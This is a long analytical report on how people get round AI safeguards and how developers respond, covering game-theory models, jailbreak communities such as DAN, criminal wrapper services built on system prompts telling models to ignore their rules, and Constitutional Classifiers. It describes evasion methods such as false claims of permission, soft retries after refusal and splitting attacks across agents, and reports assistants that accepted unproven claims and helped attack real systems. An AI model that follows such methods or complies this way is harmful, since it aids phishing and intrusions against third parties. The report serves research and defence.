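Developers usually respond to new attacks by retraining on recent data, without working out an optimal rule in advance. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked when repeated retraining settles on a stable model. They call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A misuse classifier is performative because people rewrite their requests in response to it.

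Let *θ* stand for the model's parameters, *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that results from deploying that model, and ℓ(*z*; *θ*) for the model's loss, or error, on an example *z*. Each round of retraining chooses

*θ*(next) = the *θ* that minimises the average of ℓ(*z*; *θ*) over examples *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*(now))

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. Whether retraining reaches such a point depends on three numbers:

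- *ε*, the sensitivity, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the parameters.
- *γ*, the strong convexity, is the least that the loss curves upwards as the parameters change. A larger *γ* means that the data single out one best model more clearly.
- *β*, the joint smoothness, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if *ε* < *γ*/*β*, retraining converges to a single stable model. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold. If it is 1 or more, retraining may never converge.

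Sensitivity is closely related to how hard it is for the attacker to adapt. In Perdomo and colleagues' simulation of loan applicants, applicants changed their features more when doing so was easier, which made *ε* larger. Retraining should therefore settle more easily when a classifier relies on features that are hard to change.

Perdomo and colleagues also give an example in which retraining never settles. In a misuse version of it, a developer predicts what share of attacks will use a certain method. Every attacker avoids the method if the prediction is one half or more, and uses it if the prediction is lower. If the model predicts 1, the share is 0, so the retrained model predicts 0, the share becomes 1, and the cycle repeats. The squared error is 1 every time, whereas it would be only 0.25 if the developer predicted one half and never retrained.

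*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a mixture of models can be stable even when no single model is. In this example, the developer could switch at random between predicting one half and predicting slightly less. Attackers would then use the method about half the time, and both predictions would be right on average.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that retraining, with suitable adjustments, can converge even when the model's influence on the data is very strong. This requires what Hardt calls a stable signal, which is some part of what the model predicts, however small, that is independent of the model. In misuse, the stable signal might be something the attacker can't do without, such as the link in a phishing email.

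### Games about language models

The contest can settle in a way that is bad for the developer or its users. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) analyses attacks spread over a sequence of requests and shows that a game which counts only malicious requests has a trivial equilibrium, in which the defender blocks every attack by refusing every request, making the model useless. Any analysis of the contest therefore has to penalise false positives, where the defender refuses harmless requests.

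A filter's average accuracy can also be misleading once the attacker can choose how to disguise a request. In *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026), the attacker always chooses the disguise that the defender's small safety filter detects worst. Suppose a filter catches 99 per cent of requests in each of nineteen disguises but only 30 per cent in a twentieth. Its average across the twenty is 96 per cent, yet an attacker who finds the twentieth succeeds 70 per cent of the time.

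Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, treat a conversation as a game in which the attacker sees each reply before writing the next prompt. A partial refusal, which declines the request but offers a safer tip, avoids immediate failure but also gives the attacker another turn.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model a race to find a weakness. The developer finds and fixes it at a rate of *m* per day before anyone exploits it, or repairs it at a rate of *μ* per day afterwards. The attacker gains *v* for each day the exploit works. Each unit of search effort costs the attacker *k* and adds *r* to the daily rate at which the attacker finds the weakness. The attacker gives up when

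*m* × *μ* ≥ *v* × *r* / *k*

Suppose *v* is $1,000, *r* is 0.01 and *k* is $50, so the right side is 0.2. If the developer repairs an exploit in one day on average, it can deter the attacker by finding weaknesses within five days. If repairs take ten days, it has to find them within half a day.

Before that point, a better defence can make the attacker try harder. With the same numbers and one-day repairs, if the developer cuts its average time to find a weakness from 100 days to 20, the attacker's best level of effort rises by 44 per cent. The chance of a successful attack still falls, from 78 to 50 per cent. A developer that saw only the extra attacks might wrongly conclude that its safeguard was failing.

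Majumdar and Chavan also show that full deterrence can cost the defender more than it saves. A developer that counts only its own losses may therefore stop short of it, even if other people bear much of the harm.

AI-text detectors can also backfire. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) models writers who choose how much of their work to give to an AI and how much to edit the result. A writer might avoid AI because its drafts contain too many clichés. A detector that looks for clichés may flag her own prose as well, so she has to edit whatever she submits. This editing would also remove the AI's clichés, so she has less reason to avoid AI and may use it more. Under some conditions, her use of AI rises however severe the penalty for being flagged. If editing were impossible, the detector could only reduce her use of AI.

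### Do the assumptions hold?

Many of these models assume that each side knows the other's costs. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, criticised earlier work for giving attackers perfect knowledge of the classifier, and studied how attackers could learn enough about it by probing. Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust defence, because attackers can learn about a classifier in this way.

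Developers don't need exact knowledge either. Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, even though they deliberately used inaccurate estimates of spammers' costs. The advice to anticipate evasion therefore holds when cost estimates are rough, but an exact break-even point such as 0.75 is unreliable.

The assumption of perfect rationality conflicts with the assumption of smooth responses. A perfectly rational person changes their features just enough to cross the line or not at all, so a tiny change in the rule can make many people switch at once. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt looked for the resulting jumps in real score distributions. American lenders commonly required a credit score of 620 for their best loans, but the distribution of scores in a 2003 dataset had no jump at 620. The distribution of New York school exam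 scores did jump at the pass mark while teachers could adjust scores, and the jump disappeared after a reform largely stopped them from doing so.

An attacker who runs thousands of automated tests on a classifier may be more like those teachers, who knew the rule and controlled the score. Someone who copies a prompt from a forum is more like an ordinary borrower. In the 2021 model, small errors in people's responses smooth out the jumps and make stable points possible again. If attackers' mistakes help a contest settle, automated attacks could make it less stable. A widely shared jailbreak could also cause a sudden jump, because many people would switch to it at once.

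The convergence theorem is harder to apply to current safeguards. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that repeated retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any one of the conditions fails. Large neural networks generally don't satisfy strong convexity. A linear probe can, if its training penalises large weights, but attackers may still respond too sharply for convergence to be guaranteed. The more modest prediction, that attackers will most quickly abandon whatever is easiest to change, doesn't depend on strong convexity or on how sharply attackers respond, and it fits the history of spam.

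The models also tend to assume that attackers' aims and options stay the same. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) shows that a defender can learn from attackers' responses without knowing their costs, but its guarantee of convergence to equilibrium holds only if the population of attackers is fixed. In AI misuse, some attackers switch to another provider, new ones arrive, and a more capable model can raise *V* for all of them.

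Majumdar and Chavan prove that if the set of possible attacks is finite, testing and repair will eventually close all of them, provided that every open attack has some minimum chance of discovery in each round, repairs work and later updates don't undo them. With a million possible attacks and a 1 per cent chance of finding each one per round, the developer could be 99 per cent sure of closing them all after about 1,840 rounds. But new capabilities create new ways to attack. If the set keeps growing, the developer can still close any particular attack eventually, but others may always be open.

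Defenders finish much faster when each repair blocks a whole family of related attacks. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks in ten equal families, and each round tests one attack at random. Blocking all of them would take about 7,500 rounds on average if each repair blocked only the attack tested, but about 29 if it blocked that attack's whole family.

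## How do people get round AI safeguards in practice?

ChatGPT's users were sharing jailbreaks within weeks of its release in November 2022. By the summer of 2023, sellers on criminal forums were charging monthly fees for chatbots they advertised as free of safeguards. In 2026 one such service cost as little as $12.99 a month on the open web, and a reseller on Telegram offered black-market access to Anthropic's Claude for $4.

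### Jailbreaks as a hobby

People shared early jailbreaks openly enough for researchers to collect them. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-sharing websites and elsewhere, and counted 1,405 jailbreaks among them. The paper is named after the best-known jailbreak, which told ChatGPT to play DAN, a character who could "do anything now" and had no rules to follow.

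Most people who posted jailbreaks were probably amateurs. Of the 803 accounts involved, 632 posted only one. But 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days and posted nine each on average. The most active, on Discord, shared 36 over 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 clusters with similar wording, which they call "communities" although they are sets of texts, not groups of people. About 91 per cent of the clusters contained fewer than nine jailbreaks, and these small clusters lasted 42 days on average. The larger ones lasted 208 days and involved 24 accounts each. Shen and colleagues suggest that people copy and vary the jailbreaks that work and soon forget the rest. But part of the difference arises because a cluster's life runs from its earliest prompt to its latest,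 so a cluster with more prompts will usually span more time.

The DAN cluster of jailbreak prompts first appeared in January 2023 and stopped spreading after October, possibly because OpenAI had learned to block it. A more elaborate cluster combined several kinds of trick, and its prompts were more than twice as long as DAN's. Jailbreaks overall grew longer during the year, with peaks in the three months when OpenAI released updated versions of ChatGPT. Attackers may have been adapting to the updates, although three coinciding months are weak evidence.

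After OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, about 71 per cent of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tried worked less than a tenth of the time. When they changed 1 per cent of the words in the most effective jailbreaks, the success rate rose from 48 to 52 per cent. Changing 5 per cent raised it to 78 per cent, and changing 10 per cent raised it to 86 per cent. OpenAI seems to have blocked particular texts more than the technique behind them, so an attacker could restore most of the lost effectiveness with a few minutes' editing.

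The study also found that five jailbreaks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that the oldest had been online for over 240 days. But the tests used versions of the models from March 2023, so they don't show that this jailbreak survived 240 days of updates. The test questions covered most of what OpenAI's policy prohibited at the time, including legal and financial advice, and many of the successes would have harmed nobody.

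Some people also kept their jailbreaks private. One cluster that began on Discord took 142 days to reach Reddit, and its users had asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. Any public collection will therefore record some jailbreaks late and miss others.

From September 2023, websites such as FlowGPT supplied about three quarters of new jailbreaks. Users of these sites could package a jailbreak with a model, so visitors no longer needed to understand the jailbreak or even see it. They only had to open a page and type a request.

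### The first paid services

Criminal sellers were already charging for the same convenience. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums, covering ChatGPT's release to October 2023. They found 25 advertisements for 14 services that offered to write malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. They also found 198 free projects of this kind on FlowGPT and Poe, legitimate sites that host user-made chatbots.

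The researchers obtained nine of the 14 paid services, two as free samples and seven by buying them. They then read the source code or monitored the network traffic to find out which model each one used. Most of them turned out to depend on OpenAI:

| Service | Advertised price | Underlying model | Status by March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | Working |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | Website closed |
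| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | Probably GPT-3.5 | Website closed |
| WolfGPT | $150 | OpenAI's Davinci-002 | Stopped when OpenAI retired the model |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | OpenAI's Davinci-003 | Stopped when OpenAI retired the model |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003, by its own account | Stopped when OpenAI retired the model |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Probably an uncensored version of Llama 2 | Working |
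| WormGPT | €109 a month | Unknown: the researchers paid but got no access | Seller had announced its closure |

Only four of the nine still worked by March 2024 (the other two were jailbreaks sold for a forum's own currency). Three of the failures had nothing to do with safeguards, because those services were built on old models that OpenAI retired in January 2024. At the end of the study, 24 of the 25 advertisements were still up, so counting them would have overestimated the number of working services.

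Criminals could easily afford these services. The most expensive cost $199 a month, while a conventional computer worm on the same kind of forum cost $399. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT also did what they promised, producing working malicious code that antivirus scanners failed to flag.

WormGPT was the most famous of these services. Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments, totalling $28,325, to two of its cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023. This is the best evidence from the period that people would pay to avoid safeguards, but it doesn't show how many of them succeeded. The researchers bought ten services and never received access to three of them, WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT. Other buyers made the same complaint on the forums, so some of WormGPT's revenue may have come from people who got nothing for their money.

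The free projects reached more people. Those on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with 3,800 for a sample of popular ordinary projects. These figures don't show what users wanted from the projects, although Lin and colleagues take them as a sign of widespread misuse. The researchers counted a project as malicious if it produced harmful content when they asked for it, but a chatbot that will write malware may also write pornography or tell rude jokes.

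Lin and colleagues reported the projects to Poe and FlowGPT in autumn 2023. In March 2024, 87 of the 125 projects on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still available.

### Rented models under criminal brands

Most of these services are wrappers. A customer types a request on the seller's website, and the seller's server adds a system prompt, a hidden block of text that tells the model what role to play and to ignore its rules. The server sends both to a commercial model, using an API key that identifies the paying account, and returns the answer under the seller's brand. The model's developer sees many requests from one account and can't tell who is behind each of them.

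By the end of 2025, wrappers around other developers' models still dominated the market for criminal AI services. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a review by Ciancaglini and Sancho for the security company Trend Micro, found no criminal service running a model it had built itself. This makes economic sense because jailbreaking someone else's model costs far less than training a competitive one. Based on what Timm and colleagues spent to find universal jailbreaks, a seller charging $12.99 a month would need 5 to 22 subscribers to recover that cost, excluding fees for using the model.

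Sellers often hide where their models come from. The operator of Xanthorox charged $300 a month for what he said was an uncensored model running on his own computers. Ciancaglini and Sancho examined it and concluded that it probably passed requests to commercial models, including a version of Google's Gemini. Google also lists Xanthorox among services that claim to be independent but rely on jailbroken commercial models.

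The WormGPT name has outlasted the original service. The seller closed that service in August 2023, according to Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a review by another security company, yet Lin and colleagues recorded payments into September. Unrelated sellers then took over the name. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes two later versions, one built on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model. Such tools typically cost €60 to €100 a month, or €5,000 for a private installation, according to the news site. Another group using the name claims to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors, a figure that Ciancaglini and Sancho doubt.

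The two security companies disagree about how stable the market is. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe a market that has consolidated around a few durable sellers, while Rapid7 calls it volatile and exposed to hype. It describes many of the smaller brands as short-lived rebrandings, and often outright scams, that sellers abandon after a takedown or a loss of reputation. The companies may disagree partly because they define survival differently. The name WormGPT, for example, has lasted since 2023, but the service behind it has changed several times.

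Kriminal, a service that became known in the summer of 2026, shows how openly such sellers can work. Its website appears in Google's search results and offers a free tier and four paid ones, from $12.99 to $99 a month. Its operators advertise it as an independent AI with no filters. In *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, the security company ThreatDown reports finding a list of Kriminal's suppliers in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. In that list, Grok is the main model, and models from Mistral and Meta handle specialist tasks. The site separately offers Claude for long documents.

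When the researchers asked the chatbot to drop its persona, it identified itself as Grok and disclosed its system prompt. What a chatbot says about itself is weak evidence, since its operators can make it give any answer, but here the answer matched the code. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) points out that the evidence for Claude is weaker. It rests on the code alone, which doesn't show how Kriminal's operators got access.

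Kriminal's homepage lists more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, but nobody has verified either number. If both are right, the average user has sent about eight messages, which seems more consistent with curiosity than with running a criminal business.

ThreatDown argues that Kriminal is hard to shut down because each supplier sees only its own part. The web host sees traffic and the payment company sees a payment, but neither sees what the customer asked for. xAI sees more, because it receives the requests themselves, each with the same hidden instructions attached. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, told The Record that xAI could in theory recognise such instructions and revoke the keys used to send them, though he expected a cat-and-mouse game. SiliconANGLE reported that neither AI company had said publicly whether it had acted against the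 accounts behind Kriminal.

Pressure on banks, which worked against spammers, is also harder to apply here because Kriminal's customers pay in cryptocurrency through a processor that doesn't check their identity.

### From tutorial to product

One skilled person can quickly turn a jailbreak into a business. In *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, written for Cato Networks, Maor (2026) follows a Russian-speaking forum user called Trim. On 13 March 2026, Trim published a free guide to six ways to get past Claude Opus's safeguards, including building up a harmless professional context before making the real request, and starting again with a softer version after a refusal. He also named other models to try if Claude kept refusing, and a place to buy a Claude key for $4. He said openly that he wanted to earn the forum's trust.

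A hundred days later Trim announced a product. It automatically scans a website for security flaws, using Claude Opus 4.8 to analyse the most serious ones, a Chinese model called GLM-5 to write reports, and fourteen conventional scanning tools. Trim offered free access to the first fifty testers and looked for partners to help make money from it. (The date of the guide is uncertain, since Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, puts it at 31 March.)

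Maor's account relies heavily on what Trim wrote, and Trim was selling a product, so his claim that one technique works 90 per cent of the time should be treated as advertising until someone tests it. Trim also said that he had adapted a leaked system prompt from Claude Fable 5, the more heavily protected model that Anthropic released in June. Maor considers this a major escalation, because an attacker who knows the exact wording of a model's rules can word prompts to get round them. That seems overstated, since a copy of the system prompt doesn't remove the model's refusal training or its classifiers. Trim's product also used Opus 4.8, not Fable 5.

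Other sellers also seem to have concentrated on older models. In June 2026, ZeroFox, a company that monitors criminal forums, found Telegram offers for jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and most other major models, but none for Fable 5. But Fable 5 had only just come out, so sellers had had little time to work on it.

### Stolen keys and replacement accounts

Some attackers avoid the risk of a ban by using someone else's account. Companies that build products on commercial models often leave their API keys exposed in public code or mobile apps, where anyone can find and copy them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on abuse of Claude, describes brokers who sell such keys to resellers, who then use each one until it runs out. The victim pays for the attacker's computing, and the misuse appears to come from the victim. The model's developer can't disable the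 stolen key without cutting off a paying customer.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think-tanks. He wrote software that found exposed keys, checked that they worked and switched between them, so his requests blended in with the legitimate owners'. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a separate fraud campaign in which a Russian-speaking operator had a jailbroken Gemini rotate stolen keys for him.

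Some resellers in this trade defraud their customers. One group claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic passwords, which the group sold to other resellers.

In December 2024 Microsoft sued members of a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft, they collected exposed customer keys, used them to enter its Azure OpenAI service, altered the service to get past its safeguards, and resold access with instructions for making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities. A US federal court let Microsoft seize a website the network depended on, and in February 2025 the company named four alleged members in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

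A lawsuit could cost a reseller much more than a ban, since a new key may cost only a few dollars. But a lawsuit takes months and works only against people the company can identify and a court can reach. The trade in stolen keys was still thriving when Anthropic described it in 2026.

Bans alone often stop people only briefly. In May 2026 Anthropic closed the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude in countries where the company doesn't offer it. One scientist had sought help with a grant application for research into making the chikungunya virus spread more easily, and a classifier blocked the request. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists it describes intended harm. The platform's operator returned within days, and within weeks he was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new names. He also changed the platform to send sensitive biology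 questions to other companies' models.

Larger organisations keep accounts in reserve. Anthropic says that operators linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's reasoning and train Alibaba's own models on it. When Anthropic banned those accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic competes with Alibaba, so it is an interested party, but the rapid replacement it describes is consistent with the earlier study of fake Twitter accounts. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts before acting against them all at once, and requires some suspicious users to prove who they are.

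### What attackers typed

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, published evidence from records of hackers' prompts to AI coding assistants. This is a different kind of evidence from sellers' claims in advertisements or developers' reports of what they caught. Assistants such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini can leave a record of prompts on the user's computer. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, Talos found such records after hackers had exposed them online by mistake.

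Most often, the hackers Talos observed simply claimed to have permission. Talos saw no encoded requests or other elaborate jailbreaks, and had expected more ingenuity from the hackers and more resistance from the models. One man wanted to send a message about an "account update" to tens of millions of addresses to find out which still worked. The AI objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". He replied that they were former users of his website, and the AI accepted this without proof and dropped its objection. The names of the data files indicated that the addresses had come from elsewhere, but the AI suggested an innocent explanation for them.

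Other users described an attack as something harmless. Security professionals practise on deliberately vulnerable systems in "capture the flag" contests, and many companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who report flaws. A Chinese-speaking operator repeatedly told an assistant that he was taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, but his targets appeared to be real AI and video services, including live surveillance cameras. The assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions for him. A Russian fraudster used his assistant's long-term memory to start every new session with the claim that all targets were approved.

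The most careful evasion Talos describes was in a toolkit called Hephaestus. Its makers divided an intrusion among more than a dozen AI agents, each with a narrow job, and worded the instructions neutrally. No agent received a request that looked like an attack, and Talos found little or no sign that any refused. The operators broke into a series of systems, mainly in Southeast Asia.

In the cases Talos describes, refusals slowed attackers and sometimes limited what they could do, although Talos concludes that safeguards gave little protection. A man with little knowledge of programming got an AI to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic, but the AI began to resist when nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions connected to the tool. He already had a basic version by then, though he had to argue for every repair. An AI refused to help a Brazilian operator with an exploit against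 a live website and with a fake login page. It did help him guess passwords after he made short claims to own the site, and he tried about 1.9 million without success. A Spanish-speaking operator argued with one model for a long time before switching to an uncensored one, which did what he wanted.

Talos also doesn't say how many hackers or logs it examined, so readers can't work out a success rate from its findings. Some of the users may have been honest. At least one appeared to be a genuine bug hunter with a detailed list of the systems he was allowed to test, and the model helped him find more than forty possible flaws. Stopping everyone who falsely claims permission would require asking people like him for proof.

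### Skill and the reasons to pay

The hackers' own skill greatly affected what they achieved. Novices in the Talos logs could produce tools that technically worked, but they couldn't improve the tools or tell why they failed. One kept asking the AI to "be creative" and find serious bugs, without knowing where it should look. An operator with moderate skills did much better. He had AI turn public research on a known flaw into a system for stealing passwords and keys, gave the system a list of 9,180 computers, and collected data from 54 of them.

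In Anthropic's own cases, AI seems to have reduced attackers' need for colleagues more than their need for knowledge of their own. Anthropic draws a broader lesson, writing that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The hacktivist with the stolen keys attacked 42 organisations and got into at least 14, which would once have taken a team. But he also built his own scanning software and used an undocumented flaw, so he was not a beginner. Two members of another group were computing students, and one of them had interned at a security company.

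People pay for Kriminal or WormGPT even though a simple claim of permission often gets past a model's refusals, partly because such claims suit some requests better than others. A person can plausibly say that he is testing his own server, but it is harder to invent an innocent reason for wanting a thousand letters from a fake bank. Buyers also want convenience and anonymity, which Rapid7 considers a large part of what these services sell. Many customers of resellers live in countries that the developer doesn't serve. A high price for access is therefore poor evidence that a model's refusals are hard to overcome.

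Attackers use more elaborate methods where safeguards are stronger. Anthropic hides most of Claude's detailed reasoning so that competitors can't train on it. One AI lab sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract that reasoning. Most failed, but the lab then ran a much larger campaign using the techniques that had worked. The operator of the biology platform wrote an automatic test to check that questions Claude would normally reject went to a more permissive model. Attackers seem to put in about as much effort as they need to, so the hackers in the Talos logs may have used crude methods because those were enough.

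### Gaps in what each observer sees

Developers have a great advantage over everyone else because they can see requests while an operation is still being prepared. Anthropic found a network of about 70 fake news websites this way and banned the account behind it before the sites had built a real audience. But developers usually can't track the material once it leaves their platform, and Anthropic relies on outside research to learn what happened next.

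Developers also see only the part of an operation that uses their own model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a growing number of attackers appear to use several models. In one case, a group that OpenAI believes came from Russia returned after a ban and had ChatGPT write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. If each company receives one harmless-looking piece of the work, none may have enough evidence to act. The Hephaestus operators exploited the same weakness by splitting a task among agents.

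Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on misuse of Gemini, Google's own research and break-ins that its staff investigated for clients. The May report describes attackers shifting to "industrial-scale" use of AI. Google announced at the same time that it had found the first attack code it believes someone developed with AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw. Investigating break-ins lets Google see attacks made with other companies' models, but only when a victim has noticed something wrong, and it can be hard to prove afterwards that AI played a part.

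The developers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, so they don't show how common any method is. It also reports that, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none of the misuse involved Fable 5 or its other most protected models. Effective safeguards may explain this. In one case, a researcher working on bird flu used only Anthropic's weakest models, where its strictest biology classifiers don't apply. But Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its best models are safe.

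Talos can compare users of several companies' models, and it saw their requests whether or not a developer had noticed them. But its logs come from people who carelessly exposed their own files and may be careless in other ways too. Most of the logs come from coding tools, so they contain a lot of hacking and little of the fraud that someone might carry out in an ordinary chat window. Researchers who study criminal markets can record prices and test products, but they rarely learn how buyers used the products.

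These observers can see little of what people do with open-weight models on their own computers, a gap that WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* also notes. The Spanish-speaking hacker's switch to an uncensored model is known only because he left his files exposed. If he hadn't, the developer of the first model would have seen only a user who argued for a while and then stopped using it.

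## Have AI developers made their safeguards harder to evade?

Many of the hackers in the Cisco Talos logs got past a model's refusals by claiming to have permission. Such claims work because the refusals depend on the model's own assessment of what the user says. Since 2025 some developers have relied more on classifiers, which run alongside the model and can block a harmful answer that it would otherwise give. The best classifiers have made jailbreaks much slower and more expensive to find, at least for requests about weapons and hacking. Other leading models were still cheap to jailbreak in the summer of 2026.

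### How a classifier works

Anthropic has published the most detail about the design of its safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, class explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines as harmless, and acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals as harmful.

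A language model that has had no refusal training then writes requests that fall under each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. Anthropic multiplies these examples by translating, paraphrasing and recasting them as known kinds of jailbreak. It also has a model invent new attacks. It then trains a separate language model as a classifier on all of these examples, mixed with ordinary harmless text so that the classifier doesn't learn to block every mention of chemistry. When a new danger appears, the company can add a rule and generate new examples.

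The 2025 system used two classifiers, one for the user's message and one for the model's answer. After each token (a word or piece of a word) the model wrote, the answer classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold.

A lower threshold blocks more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones. Suppose a medical question about nerve agents scores 0.4 and a request for instructions to make one scores 0.9. A threshold of 0.8 separates them, but a disguised version of the dangerous request might score only 0.5 and get through. A threshold of 0.3 would block both the disguised request and the medical question. In its research, Anthropic chooses the threshold based on the rate of false positives it will accept. It runs the classifier on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and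 sets the threshold so that the classifier blocks 0.1 per cent of them.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests to its most capable models that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". Many jailbreaks get only slightly past the classifier's boundary, and if the margin is wide, the requests they get through are still harmless. The school in the earlier example similarly asked for 140 books because it wanted families with 100.

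### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

To test a prototype classifier, Anthropic invited 405 people to get past it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After more than 3,000 hours of work by Anthropic's estimate, nobody had got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One participant seemed to have succeeded, but had found a bug that let the surrounding software keep sending text for a moment after the classifier had flagged it.

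The prototype refused too many harmless requests for general use, so Sharma and colleagues trained a more lenient version. In automated tests, this version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. It raised the share of ordinary requests that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent. The 3,000 hours therefore apply to the prototype and the 0.38 points to the later version, although the paper's abstract gives the two figures almost side by side. Anthropic later reported that a participant in a bounty programme on the classifiers had found a universal jailbreak.

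Further testing exposed a weakness in checking questions and answers separately. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through an innocent-looking text, or have the model answer in a code that made sense only alongside the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two separate classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the question and answer together. This worked better but took 50% more computing power to run.

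They then reduced the computation needed by screening in two stages. In the final version, a linear probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5 per cent of it to a larger classifier. The probe can be oversensitive because the classifier can still clear a conversation that the probe flags. The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so combining them catches more than combining two ordinary classifiers does.

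Red-teamers attacked each design with eight questions about weapons. In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it got answers detailed enough to be useful on more than five of the questions.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Jailbreaks per million attempts | Real requests refused | Added computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
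| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage screening | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two-stage screening with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The fall in compute use is large and well measured. The final design adds only about 1 per cent to the compute needed to run a model. The evidence on robustness is weaker because successful jailbreaks were rare. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of producing one or none. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. But experts working outside the bounty programme, with automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design that lacked a probe.

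Anthropic also advertises an 87 per cent drop in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. But the table shows that the old design, with newly trained classifiers, refused only 0.073 per cent of these requests. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from better training and calibration rather than the new architecture.

Even a jailbreak that works may give the attacker worse answers. In a test by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74 per cent to 49 per cent with one attack and 32 per cent with another. An amateur who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one would struggle to use the results. But the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy less.

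Other developers' filters have also done well in tests. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2026) reports that nearly every jailbreak technique it tested could be detected by at least one filter, and that earlier studies may have exaggerated the danger by attacking models without their filters. To get the full benefit, however, a developer might have to run several filters at once, which would wrongly flag more harmless requests. If ten filters each wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless requests, and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would flag almost 10 per cent.

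### Retraining on one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, mention one leading defence that people broke within hours of its release. They propose that developers accept that some jailbreaks will succeed, watch for them and repair the safeguard quickly.

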